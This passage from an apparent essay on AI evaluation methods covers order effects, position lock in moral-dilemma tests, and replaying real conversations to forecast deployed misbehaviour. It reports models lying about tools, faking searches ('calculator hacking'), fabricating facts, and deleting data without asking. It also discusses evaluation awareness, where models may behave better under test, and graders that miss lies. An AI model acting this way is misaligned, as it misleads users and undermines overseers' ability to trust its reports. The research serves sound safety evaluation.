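A model would also be unsafe if it ignored conversation history. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message can seem harmless on its own but form part of a worrying pattern in a long conversation. An ordinary fact in an earlier message can also make a plan dangerous.

*DailySafe* (2026) tested this with 60 everyday cases, each in two versions. Only one earlier user message differed between the versions, while the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies stayed the same. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres. In one version the user has said earlier that the vehicle is 2.26 metres high, and in the other 2.00 metres. The table shows how often each model supported the user's plan.

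| Model | History makes the plan risky | History makes the plan safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

All four models used the earlier message well. In a fresh context, the final request would be the same in both versions, so a tester could not tell whether a model that went ahead was being careless or sensible.

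Claude Opus 5.5 supported the fewest risky plans, but it also failed to support 27% of the safe ones, compared with 15% for GPT-6 Sol. Some of the replies that didn't support safe plans may have been reasonable requests for more information. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified all the replies, including its own, which may have affected the comparison.

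## What counterbalancing removes and what it hides

Researchers usually deal with order effects by *counterbalancing*, or using different orders equally often so that no question always has the same position. They also counterbalance the answer options within a question. Counterbalancing makes comparisons fairer, but the order effects are still in the data, and averaging over the orders can hide them.

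### Ordering four questions

A tester could use all 24 possible orders of four questions, but ten questions have more than 3.6 million orders, so the tester has to choose which ones to use.

The simplest way to counterbalance question order is to pick a new random order for each conversation. Over many conversations, every question comes first about equally often, but a small test can be badly unbalanced. With four questions and only four conversations, there is a 32% chance that question 1 never comes first.

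In a *rotation*, each conversation starts one question later than the previous one, and the skipped questions move to the end. The table shows a rotation beside a more elaborate scheme, the Williams design.

| Conversation | Rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Second | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| Third | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Fourth | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |

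Both schemes are *Latin squares*, meaning that every question appears once in each conversation and once in each position. If a model does worse on whichever question comes last, the scores for all four questions drop equally.

But in this rotation, question 2 comes directly after question 1 in three of the four conversations, and never directly after 3 or 4. If question 1 contains a hint about question 2, question 2 will look easier than it is, however often the tester repeats the rotation. Researchers still use rotations. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research in Counter-Strike* (2026) describes one with six categories of game settings, in which each category directly follows the same other category in five of the six groups of players. The researchers combined it with three other methods of balancing.

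Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to also balance which item comes directly before which. In the right-hand column of the table, each of the twelve possible ordered pairs of neighbours, such as 1 then 2 or 4 then 3, occurs exactly once. This is useful because, as Pew Research Center notes, the questions directly before another are especially likely to provide context for it.

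*Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects*, a guide from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, explains how to construct the design. For four questions, the first order alternates between low and high numbers (1, 2, 4, 3), and each later order adds one to every number, with 4 becoming 1. Counting in a circle, with 1 after 4, the steps between neighbours in the first order are one, two and three places. Adding one to every number keeps these steps the same, so across the four orders each question comes directly before each of the others. With an odd number of questions, taking each step once would lead back to the starting question, so the method adds a second set of orders that reverses the first. Six questions therefore need six orders, but seven need fourteen.

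The design balances only which question comes immediately before each one. In the table, for example, question 3 never comes two places after question 1. Questions further back stay in the conversation and can still affect the answer. Williams also describes designs that balance all the earlier positions, which would take twelve orders for four questions. These designs assume that the influence of one earlier question doesn't depend on the others.

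A tester who wants to measure carryover can also repeat the last question in each order, as in 1, 2, 4, 3, 3, so that each question follows itself as often as it follows any other. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, call such a design strongly balanced and use it to estimate a separate carryover effect for each treatment.

When a test has hundreds of items, testers can balance the order of item types instead. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* (2021), each participant rated 372 sentences, and a Williams design made the transitions between sentence types equally frequent. A benchmark could do the same with code, mathematics and moral questions.

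### Different orders in different years

How a tester assigns the orders also matters. Until 1988, the General Social Survey included most of its questions in two of every three surveys, as Smith (1988) explains in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*. The questions that came before a given question therefore changed from one survey to the next, in a three-survey cycle.

One question was about whether people can be trusted. In the 1983 and 1986 surveys, it mostly came after three questions about crime, and 37.4% of respondents said yes. In the 1984 and 1987 order, it came after a mixture of questions, including some on job values and how exciting life is, and 45.9% said yes. Someone who compared 1983 with 1984 without knowing that the order had changed might think that Americans had become much more trusting.

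In 1988, the survey began using all three versions every year, each with a random third of the respondents. Trust was still lower after the crime questions, at 34.6% versus 43.3% in 1988 and 34.2% versus 47.4% in 1989. Changes in opinion between years can't explain these gaps, because each comparison is between random groups in the same year.

Smith judged that question order had probably affected 11 or 12 of more than 500 variables, by an average of 7.5 percentage points. Counterbalancing only adjacent questions would not have removed all of these effects. For example, more people reported belonging to a church organisation if they had already answered questions about pornography, even though questions about 14 other kinds of group came in between.

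A developer who adds or removes questions between tests of two model versions could make the same mistake.

### Carryover and the wash-out period

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give two treatments to the same patient. In a simple *crossover trial*, half the patients receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. Each patient serves as their own control, so the trial usually needs fewer people than one that gives each patient a single treatment. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways the order can matter. *Carryover* occurs when the effect of the first treatment persists into the second period. A *period effect* is a change over time that would happen with either treatment, such as a seasonal allergy improving.

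If the two groups are the same size, a period effect cancels out of the comparison between treatments, but carryover does not. Suppose a trial compares a painkiller with a placebo and finds these average improvements:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, then placebo | 10 points | 4 points |
| Placebo, then painkiller | 0 points | 10 points |

The painkiller's true benefit may be 10 points, with 4 points remaining when the first group switches to the placebo. The measured difference between painkiller and placebo is then 6 points in the first group and 10 in the second, and the average of 8 underestimates the benefit. Carryover usually causes an underestimate, according to Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024) in *Including variants on randomized trials*. Only the first group is likely to have much carryover, because a placebo has little effect to carry over, as *Design,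 Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (2015) notes.

But the same four numbers could occur without any carryover. The painkiller might improve scores by 8 points, everyone might improve by 2 points in the second period, and the first group might do 2 points better in both periods. We can't tell from these averages alone which explanation is right.

Researchers used to test for carryover and discard the second period's data if they found it. Higgins and colleagues call this practice discredited, because a chance difference between the groups can make the test positive. Dwan and colleagues recommend that researchers justify in advance their assumption that carryover is negligible. Researchers often do this by including a *wash-out period*, a gap that lets the first treatment wear off. One trial left two weeks between drugs, at least five half-lives of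 each, so about 3% or less of the first drug would remain. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (2026) also favours preventing carryover where possible, since modelling it requires more assumptions.

For a language model, a fresh context is equivalent to a wash-out period. It takes no time and removes the earlier items completely, as long as no memory feature brings them back. If every item has its own fresh context, the tester doesn't need to counterbalance the order.

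The tester still needs to counterbalance anything whose order within a single prompt could matter, such as answer options, worked examples, or two replies for a grader to compare. A provider may also change a model during the test, which could cause period effects. When comparing two models, alternating between them is therefore safer than finishing one before starting the other.

To measure how a model behaves after other questions, a tester has to keep those questions in the conversation and should counterbalance their order.

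### What an average can hide

In the Gallup poll on Clinton and Gore, Clinton's rating was 50% when pollsters asked about him first and 57% when they asked about him second. His counterbalanced rating is 53.5%, which matches the rating in neither order. It would be the right figure if people considered Clinton first half the time. If they considered him first 90% of the time, the right figure would be 50.7%.

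An average can also hide an order effect completely. Suppose a tester asks a model four questions many times, half the time in reverse order, and gets these success rates:

| | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Question 2 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Question 3 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Question 4 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

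Every average is 70%, including the average for each position in the conversation. But reversing the order changes the score on every question by 20 points. This is an *order-by-item interaction*, which means that the effect of order depends on the item.

Groups of people can also react in opposite ways. In one experiment, Smith compared answers to a question about taxes when it was asked before and after questions about government spending. The order shifted the answers of the strongest opponents of spending by 7 points in one direction and the answers of other groups by 10 to 25 points in the other. The 7-point shift could be due to chance, since only about 90 of these opponents answered in each order. The Qwen result in Cai and colleagues' housing survey is a clearer example of opposite effects canceling out.

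Counterbalancing the answer options can hide a different problem. Suppose a model has to choose between X and Y many times, and X comes first half the time.

| | Chooses X when X is first | Chooses X when X is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always prefers X | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the options are shown in both orders equally often, a model that always picks the first one chooses option X half the time on average, the same as a model with no preference. Its answers can't show whether it would favour X if it responded to the content.

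### Position lock in moral choices

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found this problem when they tested the values of nine models. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no rule to settle the answer, such as a choice between consistency and mercy. The prompts were in Korean, and the models had to answer with a single letter, A or B. They answered each dilemma 40 times, with the options' letters swapped for half of the attempts.

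The researchers used a score called *extremity* to measure how strongly a model favoured one side of a dilemma. If p is the share of answers that favour a particular side, extremity is the average of 2 × |p − 0.5| over all the dilemmas. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it chooses each side half the time. Testers may take a low score to mean that a model is neutral or undecided.

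On a dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because the letters were swapped halfway, it chose each side 20 times, which gives an extremity of 0. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped, choosing the same side 93% of the time.

Won and colleagues call the first pattern *position lock*. They count a dilemma as locked if the letter the model picks most often is the same in both arrangements. The table shows six of the models.

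| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The other three models (Claude Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) each had an extremity of about 0.8 and one to three locked dilemmas. Across all nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. The researchers explain that this is mostly arithmetic. A locked dilemma adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model with 11 of 18 locked can hardly score above 0.39.

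Some dilemmas will look locked just by chance. A model that chose letters at random would pick the same letter most often in both arrangements on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas (34%). DeepSeek and Opus had more locked dilemmas than chance would readily explain, but Won and colleagues consider Sonnet's nine inconclusive.

I think the evidence about Sonnet is stronger than that. The figure of six dilemmas expected to lock by chance assumes a model with no preference on any dilemma. But Sonnet's extremity averaged 0.87 on the nine that were not locked, so it could have been choosing at random on at most one or two of those. If it had also been choosing at random on the locked dilemmas, only three or four would have locked by chance.

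#### The effect of how testers reach the model

Won and colleagues first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, which adds its own system prompt. They then sent the questions directly through Anthropic's developer interface, and repeated this with reasoning allowed. They also retested DeepSeek, which they had first tested through a third-party program. The table shows extremity, with the share of locked dilemmas in brackets.

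| Model | Through a program | Direct | Direct, reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (61%) | 0.66 (39%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (50%) | 0.79 (28%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 (100%) | no reply | 0.63 (22%) |

The low scores therefore can't be fixed traits of these models. Won and colleagues suggest that position lock weakens as a model has more opportunity to reason, but this explains only part of the change in Opus. Reasoning was off in both of the first two conditions, yet between them Opus's extremity rose and more than half of the fall in its locked dilemmas occurred. When Opus could reason, it did so on only 18% of attempts.

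Adding a typical agent system prompt to the direct requests changed the share of answers favouring a given side by an average of 17 percentage points in Opus and 13 in Sonnet. Opus, which had refused to choose on 85 of 720 attempts without the prompt, stopped refusing. But its answers came no closer to those it gave through Anthropic's program, so the cause of the original lock is still uncertain.

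Won and colleagues regard a locked answer as an invalid measure of values, but it is still part of how the model behaves. Someone who asks for a one-letter answer under the same conditions may get a recommendation that depends on which option they listed first.

### What to report besides the average

Won and colleagues propose a five-step check:

1. Ask every question with the options in both arrangements.
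2. Record whether the model's most common letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked questions beside every extremity score.
4. Do not interpret a low extremity score until you have ruled out position lock, allowing for the number of locked questions expected by chance.
5. If many questions are locked, also report extremity for the others.

On the dilemmas that were not locked, Opus had an extremity of 0.62, compared with 0.34 overall. This doesn't show what Opus would prefer on the locked ones, because a dilemma may be less likely to lock when the model has a strong preference.

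The second step uses only the most common letter, so a model that answers B 20 times out of 20 in both arrangements counts the same as one that answers B 11 times out of 20 in both, although the second result could easily be chance. Reporting how often the model chose each letter in each arrangement would distinguish the two cases.

Combining the letter counts from both arrangements would hide a model's consistent preference for one side of a dilemma. In a follow-up test in English, Claude Opus 5 answered A between 48% and 51% of the time, yet its extremity was between 0.93 and 0.96. Swapping the letters produces an even split on each dilemma, because a model that always chooses the same side answers A in one arrangement and B in the other. Won and colleagues instead attribute the even split to opposite preferences on different dilemmas, but the swap would produce it without them.

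Testers should also report how often a model chooses neither option. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 39 replies were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The researchers' original software picked a letter out of these replies, which made the dilemma look locked although Haiku had mostly declined to answer.

Comparisons between models are more reliable if they focus on dilemmas where two models clearly favour opposite sides. A locked model stays close to 50%, so it rarely appears to clearly oppose another model. Dilemmas with clear opposition accounted for 73% to 88% of the total difference between Grok 3 and each of five other models, although the exact shares are uncertain because there were only 18 dilemmas.

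When several questions share a conversation, testers should report each question's score in each order, as well as how much the order effect varies between questions. Some of that variation will be chance. If a model succeeds half the time and the tester makes 40 attempts in each order, the difference between the two orders has a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 200 attempts in each, it falls to 5. The tester can also run the same order twice to see how much the scores vary by chance.

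## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Counterbalancing prevents any question from benefiting from its position, but the tester still invents the questions and their order. For realistic histories, the tester can use replay, where a new model writes the next reply in a recorded conversation.

### One message with three histories

In Tannenbaum's experiment, described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini's answer to the last message of a real conversation changed materially in 44.7% of cases when the history was removed, and in 30.8% when a short summary replaced it. GPT-5.5 judged this by comparing the answers under random labels.

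A difference was material only if it could change what the user did. For example, the model might recommend something else, ignore a limit the user had set, or ask a question instead of answering. Differences in wording, tone or detail did not count. Removing the history changed the recommendation or conclusion in 26.7% of cases. The answer with the full history scored higher than the answer without it in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%.

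These averages combine conversations from two very different sources, half from a private commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public research dataset. Removing the history made a material difference in 68.5% of the commercial conversations and 35.4% of the PRISM ones. The 44.7% figure is weighted towards PRISM, which had more eligible conversations (1,384, compared with 544), so it does not describe any particular product.

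Evaluators cannot easily avoid the problem by choosing final messages that look self-contained. Tannenbaum grouped the conversations by how many signs they showed that the last message depended on earlier ones, such as words that refer back. Even in the group with the fewest signs, 31.0% of the answers changed materially without the history.

Because each condition had only one answer, ordinary variation between attempts adds to both rates. If it adds about equally to each, it can't explain the 13.9-point gap (95% interval 4.9 to 24.1). But the 30.8% could come mostly from variation, mostly from what the summary left out, or from some of each.

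GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 44 of 48 cases when it judged them again with the answers in a different order. This shows that its verdicts were consistent, but not that a person would agree with them. Tannenbaum works at Aiso, a company in Tel Aviv. The effect was larger in the commercial conversations, which outsiders cannot check. The model also received each conversation as quoted text inside a research instruction, not in the form it would in a chat product.

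### From recorded conversations to a forecast

A developer about to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave in the conversations it is going to have. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate this with a method they call deployment simulation. For GPT-5.4, it had five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, and discard everything after each one.
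2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, count how often it finds each kind of misbehaviour, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

In the notation used earlier, the forecast for a new model X from the conversations of an older model Y is

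r(X→Y) = Σ p_Y(q, h) × s_X(q, h)

The scores s come from the new model, but the mix of questions and histories p comes from conversations with the old one. The real rate, r(X), uses the mix that the new model receives after release.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The grading model, GPT-5, checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful or disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's use.

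The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

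*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

Most errors were much smaller. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

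### Whether the forecasts beat simpler methods

Replay was good at predicting whether large changes would be increases or decreases. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%).

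Three of the existing test's six errors were about extremism. The test had found no extremism violations in any of the models, so it could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10. Replay's correct answers on extremism depended on very few replies. One was a forecast rise from 0.7 to 1.3 violating replies per 100,000, which is about one extra reply in 200,000. When the smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

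A developer could also assume that every rate will stay the same, and replay did not clearly improve on that assumption. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test did not show that replay was better (p = 0.66).

Replay did better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories selected for changing that much. A developer also cannot tell before release which categories those will be.

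The average score depended heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. It measured how improbable the number of cases later observed was under each forecast, so common behaviours counted for more. Replay would have had the better average without fabricated facts, its worst category, but it would be unfair to judge a method after dropping that category. The test is better read as inconclusive than as proof that replay adds nothing.

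Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates (on a logarithmic scale) across 60 combinations of category and release. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the real rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's earlier rates.

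The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. The paper reports the corrected results, which make replay look less good by comparison.

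The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, has had only one real success. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. They found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They take this to rule out any new misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the search never misses a misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

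### Separating borrowed history from bad simulation

A forecast can fail because the new model's conversations differ from the old model's, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after the release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

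forecast ÷ real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first ratio compares rates from two sources of conversations, using the same model and simulation. The second compares the rate in replay with the rate in real use, with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment in both cases. If changing the conversations doubles the rate and the simulation halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

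In the worst cases, the first error was smaller than the error from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfect, the forecast for any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the simulation must have accounted for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was their software for sampling replies, which differed from the real product's. They say they have since fixed this.

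This is useful evidence about borrowed history because GPT-5.2's conversations, unlike GPT-5.4's own, contain replies that GPT-5.4 did not write. But the users were also asking different things, so the factor of 2.5 reflects both changes, which may partly cancel in some categories. The two models are also closely related, and another model's replies might have a larger effect when the models behave very differently.

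The choice of weeks matters too, because for a typical category the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

#### Comparing two simulations

One way to reduce the simulation error is to simulate both the old and the new model and compare the results. If the simulation lowers both rates by the same proportion, the error cancels out of the comparison.

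The published figures for harassment show how this can work. The simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. A developer who applied that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have forecast about 54 for GPT-5.4. This is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5, though it still wrongly predicts a decrease. For sexual content, the same calculation is less accurate than the direct forecast, giving 81 rather than 92 when the real rate was 110.

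OpenAI has since adopted this kind of comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had with GPT-5.5. It forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful mental-health replies will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The report used a lenient 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one category in ten would pass by chance even if nothing had changed.

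The comparison also gives GPT-5.5 its own history and GPT-5.6 Sol a borrowed one, so any effect of borrowed history remains in the result.

OpenAI measured the simulation error again by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But the company had changed its method so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. The main advantage of a forecast over an ordinary test score is that anyone with the later data can check whether it was right, and this requires the method to stay the same until then.

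### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on the state of those systems at that moment. Testers usually can't restore all of that state. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because the model could delete data that the test is supposed to protect.

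Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 continued work that GPT-5.4 had originally done. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. If the new model ran the same command as the old one, for example, the simulator could return the same result.

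To measure realism, GPT-5.4 was shown a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original run becomes less helpful as the new model departs from it, so simulation is likely to be least reliable where the two models behave most differently.

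The figures were somewhat lower for OpenAI's later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in both cases and may be better at spotting simulations than GPT-5.4, so the simulations didn't necessarily become less realistic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Both models continued the same tasks from the same point, so task difficulty can't explain the difference.

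There is some evidence that such comparisons predict real use. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction did not rely only on conversations with the older model.

### Whether a model recognises a replay

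*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in use. Replaying real conversations should reduce this problem, because people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could recognize replayed conversations as tests. They compared its real ChatGPT conversations with replays of GPT-5.2 conversations and with traditional tests, including competition mathematics, coding problems and tests designed to elicit deception. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as a test or not. Other monitors searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 generated before replying for signs that it was aware of being tested.

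| | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test by a separate copy | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The figures in the first row measure how recognisable the tests are, not how often the model thought about being tested while it worked. The separate copy usually relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it classed as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

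In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, so the comparison would not reveal whether a model that continues another model's conversation detects that the earlier replies are unlike its own.

The advantage is less certain with newer models. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the mixture of models that did the original work. These percentages aren't comparable with the 5.1% above, because they come from reading the model's reasoning during coding tasks, while the 5.1% came from asking a separate copy to classify chats. But Astra and Sol received the same tasks with the same kind of simulated tools, so the difference between their rates is due to the models.

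OpenAI also compared the two models on only those tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks, so awareness that appears in the reasoning does not explain its better result. Unstated awareness could still have an effect. The same system card reports almost identical rates of reasoning about grading or monitoring in real and simulated coding work, which is more encouraging for the method.

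The trend may continue. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. This finding is not specific to replays.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't usually obtain a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases,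 compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The method could detect a fault specific to one model and absent from the old conversations. On WildChat, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real-world rate.

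Individual forecasts can still be far off. The margin of error that covers 95% of them is a factor of about 11 in either direction. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a failure occurs in 10 or 50 of every 100,000 replies.

For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat is also a poor source of long histories, so it is of little use for studying whether a model becomes less careful after thirty turns. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

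Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grading model, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, while the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. That is understandable, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model expressed doubt in its reasoning.

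Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from companies that would never share their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models.

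Surprisingly, ordinary old chats and invented emergencies give nearly the same ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure a general tendency to behave safely, or that common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgment about refusals, may largely determine the Petri scores too. An OpenAI model judging OpenAI's competitors may also be biased. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

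### What one replayed reply leaves out

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. If a new model tends to invent a fact in its first reply and rely on it in its third, a replay of the third reply may miss the problem because it starts from the old model's first two. Huang and colleagues found faults of this kind in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. That is reassuring for their 20 categories, but the effect on whether the model's answers are correct or consistent could still be larger.

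The user's messages stay the same when a conversation is replayed with a new model. If a user wrote "No, I meant the other one" because GPT-5.2 had misunderstood, the new model receives that complaint and the wrong answer that caused it, even if it would have understood the first time. If the new model would have made a different mistake, the replay doesn't include the complaint the user would have made about it. Old conversations also lack the new kinds of work that users bring to a more capable model.

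Testers can let the conversation develop by having another model play the user. For tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI uses simulated users that respond to what the tested model writes, and checks each of its replies for violations. Such a test can reveal problems that build up over many turns. But OpenAI designed these simulated users to be difficult, so the results don't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use.

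Replay can also miss rare harms. If a failure occurs in a fraction f of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing a case. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial tests for rarer dangers. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include a larger share of risky conversations than occurs in real use, then correct for this when calculating the rate. This would still miss a danger that arises only from a new capability that no user has yet asked for.

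Every rate also depends on the grading model. The fifth step compares the forecast with real use, but it uses the same grader for both. If the grader misses half of a model's lies in both the replays and the real conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be. Checking a sample of the replies by hand would reveal this, but even a careful reader can't detect a lie if the only evidence is in reasoning that the model did not write down.

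## A design for estimating deployed behaviour

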